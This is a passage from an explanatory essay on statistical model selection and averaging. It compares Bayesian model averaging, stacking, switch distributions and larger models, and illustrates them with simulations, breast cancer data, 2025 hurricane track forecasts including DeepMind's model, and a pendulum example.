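Which model is nearest also depends on the score. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of the data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other 20% have the same centre but a standard deviation of 10. One candidate model describes the 80% exactly. The other is centred on 3 but gives extreme values a higher probability. For an observation of 20, the log score's penalty is about 201 nats for the first candidate and about 9 for the second, so the log score favours the model with the wrong centre. The paper proposes scores that limit the penalty for such extreme observations, and these can favour the candidate that describes most of the data well. BMA always uses the log score, whatever the forecast is for.

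### An even blend of two models

BMA can discard a model that correctly describes half of the true process. Suppose that each night the wind at a harbour is equally likely to come from the sea or the land, independently of other nights. Fog follows 80% of sea winds and 20% of land winds, but nobody records the wind. In one model the wind always comes from the sea, so the probability of fog is 0.8, and in the other it always comes from the land, so the probability is 0.2. The true process is an equal mixture of the two models, and the true probability of fog is 0.5.

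Each foggy morning multiplies the odds in favour of the sea model by 4, and each clear morning divides them by 4. If 52 of the first 100 mornings are foggy, the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1. BMA then gives the sea model a weight of 0.996 and forecasts a 0.80 probability of fog, although barely half of the mornings have been foggy.

This is typical. After 100 mornings, there is a 76% chance that one model has a weight above 0.99, and after 10,000 mornings the chance is 98%. Which model is ahead depends on chance, and the lead can change. Either model alone has an expected log score of −0.92 per morning, compared with −0.69 for the even blend.

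Minka (2002) explains in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that BMA is a form of "soft model selection". It assumes that a single model produced all the data and spreads weight across several models only while the data cannot show which one did. Minka was responding to experiments by Pedro Domingos in which BMA had done worse than other ways of combining models.

In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each candidate model predicts membership from a single circle. An equal-weight vote among the three models is always right. BMA instead concentrates its weight on the circle most likely to have produced the data by itself, so its accuracy falls as the training data increase. Minka notes that even if two models have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA eventually gives all the weight to the slightly better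 one.

His remedy is to apply BMA to combinations of models, so that each hypothesis is a different set of voting weights. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues take up the same idea in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. In the harbour example, a forecaster who starts with an even prior over all blends of the two models would put the probability of fog at about 0.52 after the same 100 mornings.

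### Switching too late

BMA can also favor a simple model for too long. A complex model often predicts worse than a simple one at first, because it has more parameters to estimate, and better later. Its weight depends on all its predictions so far, so it gets most of the weight only after its later gains offset its early losses.

Van Erven and colleagues demonstrate this with the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the one before it, and a more complex model uses the previous two. With an alphabet of 50 characters, the simpler model would have 2,450 free parameters and the complex model 122,500. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, by a total of about 40,000 bits. The complex model then predicted better, but its total did not catch up until about character 310,000. Between those points, BMA continued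 to predict like the simpler model and lost about 40,000 bits relative to the complex one, or 0.19 bits per character.

Their solution, the switch distribution, puts the prior on sequences of models instead of on single models. One such sequence uses the simple model for the first 100,000 characters and the complex one after that. On the novel, the switch distribution began to follow the complex model almost as soon as that model predicted better. Not knowing when to switch increases the loss only slightly. If a single switch is equally likely at any of 310,000 points, the forecaster loses at most about 18 bits more than someone who knew the right moment.

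Van Erven and colleagues call the two models very crude and use them only as an illustration. They also prove that the switch distribution learns at the best possible rate in some settings where ever larger models approach the truth without reaching it. BMA can be slower there by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. For this reason, *Learning with Random Learning Rates* (2018) uses the switch distribution instead of BMA to combine classifiers in a neural network. But the switch distribution still relies on one model at a time, so it would not find the blend in the harbour example.

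### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast best on held-out data. David Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for forecasts that are single numbers, and Yao and colleagues extended it to probabilistic forecasts. With K models, they choose the weights w₁ to w_K that maximise:

(1/n) Σᵢ ln [Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)]

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Here y₋ᵢ means all the observations except the i-th, so each model predicts every observation from a fit to the others. Fitting each model n times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate these predictions by reweighting the results of a single fit.

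The harbour models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a morning doesn't change their predictions. If the sea model has weight w, the combined probability of fog is 0.2 + 0.6w. The log score is highest when this equals the observed frequency of 0.52, which gives a weight of 0.53. BMA gave the sea model a weight of 0.996 on the same data, because it weights each model by the probability that it produced all 100 mornings.

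In simulations by Yao and colleagues using the eight normal models, stacking had a better log score than BMA except in extremely small samples. Adding copies of the model centred on 4 made BMA worse but left stacking unchanged, because copies add no new combinations.

They then simulated an outcome that depended on 15 predictors and tested 15 candidate models, each with only one of them. Stacking again predicted best. BMA always beat selecting a single model, but its advantage vanished as the sample grew. In another test, one candidate contained all 15 predictors and was therefore the true model. Most methods found it in large samples, but BMA did much worse because of the priors on the coefficients, so BMA can perform poorly even when a candidate is true.

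Stacking needs enough data to estimate how well each model predicts. Yao and colleagues found that these estimates were poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, in which case the stacking weights can be unstable.

Another limit is that stacking can only mix forecasts. In the simulation with 15 predictors, the true outcome was the sum of their effects, but a mixture treats each case as if only one predictor mattered. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, stresses that such mixtures cannot reproduce outcomes generated in another way. Stacking single-number forecasts avoids this problem because numbers can be added, and *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports that letting their weights add up to something other than 1 might improve predictions. But a forecast that gets the average right can still get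 the spread wrong. Giving about two-thirds of the weight to the model centred on 1 and one-third to the model centred on 8 yields the correct average of 3.4 but a very poor probability distribution.

Stacking also assumes that new cases will resemble the held-out ones. The Challenger curves nearly coincided at the temperatures of past flights, so data from those flights provided little basis for weighting the curves at 31°F.

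### One larger model

Yao and colleagues prefer not to combine models if someone can build a larger model that contains them as special cases, an approach Draper called continuous model expansion. For the eight normal models, the larger model is a normal distribution whose centre can be any number, including the true value, 3.4, which none of the eight had. After 100 observations, it loses only about 0.005 nats per new observation compared with the true distribution, and the loss keeps shrinking as more data arrive. The blend of the models centred on 3 and 4 loses 0.011 however much data there is.

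Gelman and Shalizi recommend fitting a model, comparing its implications with the data, and expanding the model where the two do not match. BMA cannot replace this check, because its weights compare the candidate models only with each other.

The main example in "Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics" is work by Andrew Gelman and his colleagues on how Americans' votes depend on income. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state. The larger model showed that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. When they later added ethnic groups and data from the 2008 election, that model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated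 the probability that any of these models was true.

One objection to fitting a larger model is that larger models overfit. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model* (2013), Nick Firoozye suggests that averaging small models might beat fitting one large model when data are scarce. Yao and colleagues found such a case. They combined three small regressions into a larger model and estimated the weights and coefficients together. With 4 to 50 observations, this model predicted worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long to run.

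### Priors that keep large models in check

Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *To select or not to select* that overfitting in Bayesian models often comes from the priors rather than from the size of the model. A common choice is to give every regression coefficient its own normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. Together, these priors assume that the predictors explain more of the outcome's variance as their number grows. With uncorrelated, standardised predictors and a noise variance of 1, the expected variance of the signal, the part of the outcome the predictors explain, equals the number of predictors. At that value, the signal makes up 83% of the outcome's variance with five predictors and 97% with 30.

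Riha and colleagues propose "predictively consistent" priors, which keep the variance of the signal bounded and stable as the model grows. Their main example puts a prior with a mean of one third on R², the share of the variation the model explains, and divides the explained variation among the predictors. A new predictor gets part of this total instead of adding to it, so most effects must be small, but none has to be exactly zero. For curves, they use priors on the whole function that limit how much it can vary.

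They tested these priors on simulated data, scoring each model on 2,000 new cases and averaging over at least 100 repetitions:

| Task | Training data | Independent normal priors | Predictively consistent priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with up to 30 predictors | 100 cases; all 30 matter | Predictions get worse as the model grows | No decline up to all 30 |
| Yes-or-no outcome with up to 30 predictors | 100 cases; all 30 matter | Predictions get worse as the model grows | Model with all 30 predicts best |
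| Adding the most useful of 50 predictors one by one | 100 or 200 cases; 15 matter | Worse than the alternative from 5 predictors onwards | Safe to use all 50 |
| Fitting a curve with up to 19 terms | 50 cases; no candidate is true | Ordinary polynomials fail at high degrees | Predictions stay stable |

The largest model with a predictively consistent prior usually predicted at least as well as the simpler models a scientist might have selected, and when it did worse, the difference was usually negligible. Riha and colleagues conclude that if selection improves predictions, the scientist should first suspect the prior. They still accept selection when a large model takes too many resources to run or is too hard to explain. In the test with 50 predictors, a method that searched for small models with predictions close to those of the largest model also predicted very well.

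There were exceptions. In a test with 100 cases and a single predictor, the model without the predictor did better when the true effect was very small, because estimating the effect added more error than ignoring it. BMA slightly beat both models over a narrow range of effect sizes. When the slope was about 0.3 or more, the model with the predictor did better by more than 4 nats in total, the margin that Riha and colleagues treat as a real difference.

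A more serious exception is that a prior that is safe for predicting outcomes can be badly wrong for estimating one particular effect. In a simulated medical trial with 150 participants and 100 background variables, a joint prior divided the explained variation among the treatment and all the other variables, which pulled the estimated treatment effect towards zero. When the signal was weak and the treatment accounted for a fifth of it, the 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time. Giving the treatment its own prior raised this to 90%, and the intervals were slightly narrower than those from a model that ignored the background variables.

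The experiments cover only models that add up separate terms, with at least as many cases as predictors. In most experiments the largest model contains the true one, so they test overfitting more than what happens when every candidate is false. Every candidate is false in the curve-fitting test and in a variant of the single-predictor test where the noise had a different shape from the one in the models, and the results there were similar.

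### Rival theories with no shared parameters

A larger model is easy to build when one candidate is a special case of another, or when changing a parameter turns one into another. The ten econometric models of the oil price had no such connection. Different teams had built them from different equations. We could always add a parameter that indicates which of the ten is right, but putting a prior on that parameter gives BMA again. A useful larger model would need a new theory of how their mechanisms fit together.

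Stacking can combine such models because it uses only their forecasts of the same quantity, but it needs many past cases in which those forecasts can be compared with outcomes. Economists who project a price decades ahead have few such cases, and those come from markets that may have changed since. They can still average the models or choose one, but they will have to rely largely on judgement to set the weights or make the choice.

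## How much averaging improves predictions

The accuracy gained by averaging models instead of picking one depends on how accurate the models are and how similar their errors are. Simple arithmetic shows the relationship, which holds for any weights, not just those of BMA.

### Error minus spread

Suppose that one model forecasts 18°C for tomorrow and another forecasts 24°C, so their equal average is 21°C. For any set of forecasts of a single number:

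squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the mean squared difference between the members and their average. Here it is 9, because each forecast is 3 degrees from 21. We can derive the identity by writing each member's error as the average's error plus the member's difference from the average. The cross term from squaring this sum disappears when we average over the members, because their differences from the average add up to zero. The identity also holds for unequal weights if we use the same weights in every term.

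| Actual temperature | Squared error of the 18°C forecast | Squared error of the 24°C forecast | Mean of the two | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 4 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 17°C | 1 | 49 | 25 | 9 | 16 |

In both cases the average's squared error is 9 lower than the mean of the two models' squared errors. The forecaster knows this in advance, because this reduction depends only on the forecasts. But if the temperature turns out to be 17°C, the first model does far better than the average. An equal average of two forecasts is more accurate than both only if the actual value falls in the middle half of the gap between them, here 19.5°C to 22.5°C.

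Averaging is therefore always at least as good, on average, as picking a member at random, as with the log score. It cannot remove an error that all the members share. If both models had forecast 21°C, the spread would have been zero and averaging would not have reduced the error.

### When an average beats the better model

A scientist who selects a model tries to pick the best one, not a random one, so the average should be compared with the better model over many forecasts. Suppose that both models are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Let the better model's typical (root-mean-square) error be 1, the other's be k, and the correlation between their errors be ρ. The mean squared error of an equal average is then:

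(1 + k² + 2ρk) / 4

This is below 1, the better model's mean squared error, when:

k < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

| Correlation between the errors | Equal average beats the better model if k is below | Reduction in typical error if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 3% |

Scientists often build models from the same data and many of the same assumptions, so the models' errors tend to be positively correlated, which limits how much averaging helps. If N equally accurate models have errors with pairwise correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times that of one model. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two models reduces the mean squared error to 75% of one model's and averaging ten reduces it to 55%, but adding more models can never reduce it below 50%.

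Unequal weights can help when one model is clearly worse. With the best possible weights, including the worse model reduces the typical error whenever ρ is below 1/k. If k is 1.3 and ρ is 0.5, an equal average barely improves on the better model, but giving the worse model a weight of about 0.25 reduces the typical error by 4.5%. But the forecaster has to estimate these weights from past errors, and mistakes in the estimates can cancel a gain of that size.

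Models on a Pareto front may differ too much in accuracy for equal averaging to help. If k, the ratio of two models' errors, is above 3, their equal average is worse than the better model alone, even if their errors are perfectly opposed. Model B has an error of 2% and model D an error of 0.4%, so k is 5 and averaging them equally is worse than using D alone. An equal average of A and B, with errors of 5% and 2%, would beat B only if their errors had a correlation below −0.65. Equal averaging is most useful for models that are nearly tied in accuracy but make different mistakes.

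### The most that averaging can save

Statisticians have studied the same question for regressions, where the candidates differ in how many predictors they include. Yang (2003) used simulations to link the benefit of averaging to doubt about the choice of model. Yuan and Yang (2005) proposed deciding between selecting and averaging by measuring how unstable the estimates are. Peng and Yang (2022) proved that averaging has a lasting advantage if the coefficients, ordered by size, shrink slowly, and a negligible one if they shrink fast.

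Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, replace these two cases with a general condition. Their candidates are nested regressions, where the first model uses one predictor and each later model adds the next predictor from a fixed list. A predictor's component is the part of the outcome it explains beyond the predictors before it. The component's strength, r, is its true size squared divided by its standard error squared. A component with r = 9 is therefore three standard errors from zero, which a conventional test would usually detect.

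We can measure the cost of each component in units of its squared standard error:

- Including the component costs 1, because its estimated size contains noise.
- Leaving it out costs r, because the model misses a real effect.
- Averaging multiplies the estimate by γ, the combined weight of the models that include the component, and costs (1 − γ)²r + γ².

Ideal selection chooses whichever of the first two options has the smaller loss, so its loss is min(r, 1). The loss from averaging is smallest when γ = r/(1 + r), where it also equals r/(1 + r).

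| Strength r | Cost under ideal selection | Cost under ideal averaging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |
| 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |

Averaging reduces prediction error most when a component is about as large as its standard error. Including such a component fully adds as much error as leaving it out, and giving it half weight is better than either. When a component is very strong or very weak, selecting a single model is already nearly right.

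Every candidate includes the first component in full, so averaging cannot reduce the error from that component. With p components, the largest possible reduction in error is (p − 1)/(2p), always less than half. Cui and Yang prove that, as data accumulate, averaging keeps a substantial advantage only if components near the noise level continue to account for a substantial share of ideal selection's error. Having many such components is not enough, because strong components and the combined contribution of weak ones can still make up most of the error.

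In one simulated pattern, the coefficients fall slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In another, they fall quickly, each being 1/e (about 37%) of the one before. With a million observations, 10,000 components and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give a saving of about 23% for the slow pattern and 8% for the fast one. Under the fast pattern, only one or two components are ever near the noise level, so the saving tends towards zero as the sample grows.

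### Ideal weights and real ones

These figures compare the best possible single model with the best possible average. Both depend on the true strengths of the components, which nobody knows. The ideal weights also differ from BMA weights, which measure the probability that each model is true.

BMA's weights can differ greatly from the ideal weights. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and two models with equal prior probabilities, one of which includes an extra component. If the component's estimated size is one standard error from zero, the BIC approximation gives the larger model a posterior probability of about 0.05. If its true size is also one standard error, the ideal weight is 0.5. BMA would then almost entirely leave out the component, even though averaging can reduce prediction error most for components of this size.

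Averaging also reduces only avoidable error, because no method can predict the noise in a new outcome. If ideal selection's error is 20 units and there are 1,000 observations, the avoidable error is 2% of the noise variance. Ideal averaging might cut that to 1.5%. The expected squared error for a new outcome would then fall from 1.020 to 1.015 times the noise variance, an improvement of only about 0.5%. A 25% reduction in avoidable error can therefore matter a great deal to someone estimating an average effect but hardly at all to someone predicting a single case.

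A large relative reduction in error from averaging can be a sign that the components are badly ordered. Suppose that ten components have no effect and an eleventh, last on the list, has a strength of 10. A nested model can include the last component only if it also includes the other ten. Ideal selection then has a prediction error of 11 units and ideal averaging has 6, a reduction of 45%. If the useful component came first, both methods would have an error of 1 unit, so moving it would help much more than averaging.

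### Detecting the gain from data

Cui and Yang propose a diagnostic that uses the data to estimate how much averaging could reduce error. It starts with the estimated sizes of the components and corrects for noise, which would otherwise make them look too large. It then compares the lowest estimated error that any single model can achieve with the lowest that any average can achieve. Under their conditions, the estimate approaches the true reduction as the sample grows.

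In simulations with 500 repetitions per setting, the diagnostic's errors generally shrank with more data, and having to estimate the noise variance made little difference. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true improvement at least as often as intended. In some settings, though, the intervals covered almost the whole possible range, from zero to nearly half, so they were little help in choosing between averaging and a single best model.

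They also connect averaging to the Rashomon set, which here contains every model whose error is within a proportion ε of the best single model's. If the smallest model in the set has a components, the largest has b, and the best single model's error is s units, then:

relative saving ≥ (b − a) / (2s) − ε

Suppose the best model's error is 20 units and the models with 9 and 21 components are both within 5% of it. Averaging can then reduce the error by at least (21 − 9)/40 − 0.05, or 25%. The proof uses an equal average of the smallest and largest models in the set, which includes half of every component between them.

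This result complicates the argument that scientists can use a simple model with almost no loss of accuracy when the Rashomon set is large. If the set covers a wide enough range of sizes, an average could predict noticeably better than both the simple model and the best single one. The advantage depends on how wide that range is relative to the error. In one simulated pattern, the number of exactly tied models grows without limit while the advantage of averaging shrinks to zero.

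Cui and Yang tested the diagnostic on the prices of 53,576 diamonds. The predictors described each diamond's weight, dimensions and quality, and the full model had 24 terms. They used a separate part of the data to rank the predictors by their correlation with the logarithm of price, then fitted the nested models to samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds and tested them on another part. They repeated this 500 times. They used Mallows' criterion, an estimate of squared error, both to select a single model and to choose the weights for an average.

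Averaging had a lower mean error on the test diamonds at every sample size, but its advantage became negligible in the larger samples. The diagnostic's estimate of the saving fell similarly. The formula for r implies this decline, because a component's strength grows in proportion to the number of observations. A component with a strength of 1 in a sample of 500 has a strength of 50 in a sample of 25,000, and the possible saving on it falls from 50% to 2%.

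### BMA on breast cancer data

Frommlet, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) tested BMA itself in *FBMS*, which presents a software package for Bayesian model selection and averaging. They used records of 686 breast cancer patients, 299 of whom had the event under study during follow-up. The nine predictors included age, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes. The researchers fitted the models to two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

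They measured accuracy with the concordance index. Among pairs of patients whose outcomes can be compared, it is roughly the proportion in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who had the event first. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The test compared BMA with selecting the most probable model and with selecting the "median probability model", which contains every term with a posterior probability above 0.5.

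| Candidate models | BMA | Most probable model | Median probability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear terms only | 0.641 | 0.624 | 0.648 |
| Nonlinear terms, one search | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| Simple nonlinear terms, 40 searches | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.675 |
| Nonlinear terms and combinations of variables, 40 searches | 0.687 | 0.683 | 0.593 |

BMA beat the most probable model in all four settings. The largest margin, 0.017, means it put about 17 more pairs in every 1,000 in the right order, and the smallest, 0.001, means one more. The choice of candidate models mattered more than the choice between averaging and selecting, since allowing simple nonlinear terms raised BMA's score from 0.641 to 0.687.

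With linear terms only, BMA predicted worse than the median probability model and, by 0.002, worse than a single model with all nine predictors. The second result fits Riha and colleagues' argument that a scientist can often use the largest model instead of averaging over smaller ones, although the nine-predictor model did not use their priors.

The median probability model did worst in the setting with the most candidates. Frommlet and colleagues explain that many of the nonlinear terms were close substitutes, so they split the posterior probability between them. A useful variable can then drop out of the model because none of its versions reaches a probability of 0.5 alone. BMA avoids this because it keeps all the versions and adds up their contributions. A scientist who prefers a single model should therefore choose the selection rule carefully, since it made a difference of 0.09 here.

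This was one split of one dataset, with about 229 patients in the test group, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance. The concordance index also measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Unlike the log score, it doesn't improve when BMA states its uncertainty more accurately.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting has a longer record, because forecasters have many models of the same storm and soon learn where it went. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's position up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it calculates the track error of its official forecasts and of the models' forecasts, which is the distance between the forecast position and its best estimate of the storm's actual position.

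Hurricane forecasters have relied heavily on "consensus aids", which combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest is a plain average. A more complex one, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights its members by their past performance and tries to correct their biases. In *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report that three consensus aids were the best models for Atlantic tracks over the 2023 to 2025 seasons. The best individual model, from the European weather centre, had about 5% lower skill at most lead times, where skill is the percentage improvement over a simple baseline.

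That comparison did not include AI models, which the Center first used in its live forecasting in 2025. One of them, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from past weather and storm records, whereas conventional models solve physical equations for the atmosphere. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes corrected consensus as the gold standard that AI models beat in the 2025 season.

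The table below shows mean track errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). TVCA is another consensus aid, and each row compares errors over the same set of forecasts.

| Hours ahead | Number of forecasts | DeepMind | HCCA | TVCA | European model | American model (GFS) | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
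| 24 | 170 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 31.1 |
| 48 | 135 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 49.2 |
| 72 | 103 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 81.4 |
| 96 | 78 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 113.9 |
| 120 | 59 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 168.5 |

The table supports averaging if we leave out DeepMind's model. HCCA beat every other individual model at every lead time, and its error at 48 hours was 19% lower than the European model's. Part of that gain may come from correcting biases rather than from averaging.

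TVCA did less well: it was more accurate than the European model at 48 and 72 hours but less accurate at 96 and 120 hours. The two-model condition suggests how this can happen, although it applies only roughly to mean distances. At 48 hours the American model's error was 1.21 times the European model's, so an equal average of the two would be more accurate than the European model if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.63. At 120 hours the ratio was 2.08, so an equal average would be less accurate than the European model even if their errors were uncorrelated.

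DeepMind's model had the lowest error from 12 to 96 hours. At 72 hours, its error was 24% below HCCA's and 18% below the official forecast's. At 120 hours, both HCCA and the official forecast had lower errors than DeepMind's model.

In the eastern Pacific, the pattern across lead times was the reverse:

| Hours ahead | Number of forecasts | DeepMind | HCCA | European model | American model (GFS) | Official forecast |
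|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 180 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 21.1 | 19.1 | 18.0 |
| 24 | 157 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.1 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| 48 | 116 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 41.1 |
| 72 | 87 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 | 52.6 |
| 96 | 66 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 99.8 | 119.0 | 77.8 |
| 120 | 49 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 136.1 | 159.1 | 111.9 |

Here HCCA was slightly better than DeepMind's model for the first day, but DeepMind's model was much better from 48 hours onwards, with 30% lower error at 96 hours.

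The official forecasts were hard to beat. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) found in *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. In 2025 the official track forecasts set no records in the Atlantic but were still more accurate there than the average of the previous five years, and in the eastern Pacific they broke records at lead times from 24 to 120 hours.

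Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard to forecast because the models' forecasts differed widely and the winds steering it were weak. The US weather agency, NOAA, reported that the official forecast was more accurate than nearly all the models, and that DeepMind's model was comparable to the official forecast or slightly better.

One season is a small sample. The 59 Atlantic forecasts at 120 hours came from a limited number of storms, and forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

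Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), however, reports that DeepMind's model has kept its lead in 2026. Up to 6 September, it had smaller track errors than all other publicly available guidance and the official forecast, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. Its advantage over the official forecast reached 30% at five days, the lead time at which it had fallen short in the Atlantic in 2025.

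### Picking the winner in advance

A fair test of choosing a single model uses the one a forecaster would have picked before the season, not the one that turned out best. Before 2025, DeepMind's model had no record in live use at the Center. A forecaster who wanted a model with an established record might well have picked the European model, which did worse than HCCA at every lead time in both oceans.

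The choice was easier by 2026 because there was good evidence that one model was much more accurate than the rest. A forecaster who picked DeepMind's model based on its 2025 results would have had the best track guidance available, at least until early September.

That evidence covers only storm tracks. HCCA predicted wind speed better than DeepMind's model at every lead time in the eastern Pacific in 2025, with mean errors at 48 hours of 10.6 knots for HCCA and 11.5 knots for DeepMind's model. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model was better than HCCA from 36 to 96 hours and slightly worse at the other lead times. A forecaster could reasonably use the single model for the track and a consensus for the winds.

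Averaging could still improve on a model that beats the consensus. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, HCCA's error was 1.31 times that of DeepMind's model. By the two-model condition, an equal average of the two would have beaten DeepMind's model if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.48. The mean errors alone are not enough to calculate that correlation.

### An average of many runs

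DeepMind's forecast is itself an average, but over many runs of one model rather than over several models. The figures in the tables are for the mean of this ensemble, in which the runs produce different possible futures for the same storm. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports 50 predictions at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

The error-minus-spread identity shows why averaging runs helps. If the model represents the uncertainty correctly, the real storm behaves like one more run, and the average of M runs has a mean squared error (1 + 1/M)/2 times that of a single run. With 50 runs, the typical error is 29% lower than a single run's. Going from 50 runs to 1,000 lowers it by only another 1%. The extra runs are more useful for estimating the chance of rare events, which is Google DeepMind's stated reason for adding them, with Melissa's rapid strengthening as an example.

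The benefit of averaging can vary by region, even for the same model. In the Atlantic in 2025, the American model's ensemble mean had an error of 192 nautical miles at 120 hours, compared with 362 for its main single run. In the eastern Pacific, the ensemble mean was slightly worse at that lead time, with an error of 165 nautical miles compared with 159.

Averaging over runs does not explain DeepMind's lead, since its rivals can average their runs too. The American ensemble mean had an error of 100 nautical miles in 72-hour Atlantic forecasts, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's ensemble mean. DeepMind also tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

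### What BMA would have done

None of these hurricane forecasts is a Bayesian model average. HCCA bases its weights on its members' past performance, which makes it closer to stacking. A plain average ignores past performance. The record of the consensus aids is therefore evidence for combining models, but not for weighting them by posterior probability.

A rough calculation suggests that, in the Atlantic, BMA would in effect have selected DeepMind's model over the European one after ten independent 72-hour forecasts. This assumes that the two models started with equal weights, that each model's errors followed a two-dimensional normal distribution, and that each model's uncertainty estimates were correct. Each forecast would then favour DeepMind's model by 2 × ln(102.7/66.5), or 0.87 nats, on average, so after ten forecasts its weight would typically be about 6,000 times the European model's.

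At 120 hours the mean errors were 173.1 and 174.5 nautical miles. Even if all 59 forecasts had been independent, they would have favoured DeepMind's model by a factor of only about 2.6. BMA would then have given it a weight of about 0.72 and the European model 0.28. BMA would therefore have selected one model for three-day forecasts but averaged the two for five-day forecasts.

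## Choosing a model by the precision an application needs

The most accurate forecast is not always necessary. In 2025, three-day track forecasts for Atlantic storms from DeepMind's model and both consensus aids had mean errors below 100 nautical miles. A shipping company that could tolerate a mean error of 100 nautical miles could have used whichever of the three was easiest to obtain.

Scorzato's suggestion to keep only the state-of-the-art models that are precise enough works the same way. Adding a preference for simplicity gives a complete rule, which is to use the simplest state-of-the-art model whose error is within the required precision.

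For the five models compared earlier, of which A, B and D are state of the art, the rule gives:

| Required precision | State-of-the-art models that qualify | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | B (2% error), D (0.4% error) | B |
| 1% | D | D |
| 0.1% | None | None |

The rule needs no prior probabilities and does not assume that any of the models is true. The user needs only a rough idea of the tolerance, because any value from 2% up to just under 5% selects B. With a tolerance of 0.1%, users learn that none of the models is good enough, which they could not learn from the weights of an average.

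The required precision is the largest error an application can tolerate, but the table lists typical errors. If B's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%, about 13% of its predictions will be off by more than 3%. Staying within 3% in 95% of predictions requires a typical error of about 1.5% or less, which only D achieves. A useful requirement therefore states both the error limit and how often predictions may exceed it.

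### A pendulum at 30 degrees

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing there and back, is 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula is accurate for small swings. For larger ones, Newton's laws give a series of corrections:

period = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

Here θ is the largest angle from the vertical, in radians. At 30 degrees, θ is 0.524 and the errors are:

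| Formula | Error in the period | Error of a clock designed with it, after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Small-angle formula | 1.7% | 25 minutes |
| With one correction term | 0.027% | 23 seconds |
| With two correction terms | 0.0005% | 0.4 seconds |

The small-angle formula is enough for a tolerance of 3%. A tolerance of 1% or 0.1% requires one correction term, and 0.001% requires two. The choice also depends on how far the pendulum swings. At 10 degrees the small-angle formula is off by only 0.19%, and its error stays below 1% up to about 23 degrees.

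These errors are relative to an ideal pendulum. Air resistance and stretching of the string also lengthen a real pendulum's period, so beyond some point adding terms to the series no longer improves the prediction.

### Whether the approximation is the simpler model

Scorzato's measure of complexity may rank the small-angle formula as more complex than the exact theory, even though the formula looks simpler, because the measure counts approximations among a model's assumptions. Newton's laws already imply the exact period, while deriving the small-angle formula requires the further assumption that the sine of the angle equals the angle. The exact theory then has fewer assumptions and is more accurate, so it rules out the formula that people use.

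Relativity raises the same difficulty. Special relativity is about as simple as Galilean relativity by Scorzato's estimate, and it is more accurate, so it rules out Galilean relativity when the full range of speeds is considered. At the speed of a car, the two differ by only a few parts in 10¹⁵, so they are equally accurate for any practical purpose. Under the rule, a car designer then has no reason to prefer Galilean relativity, although car designers do use it.

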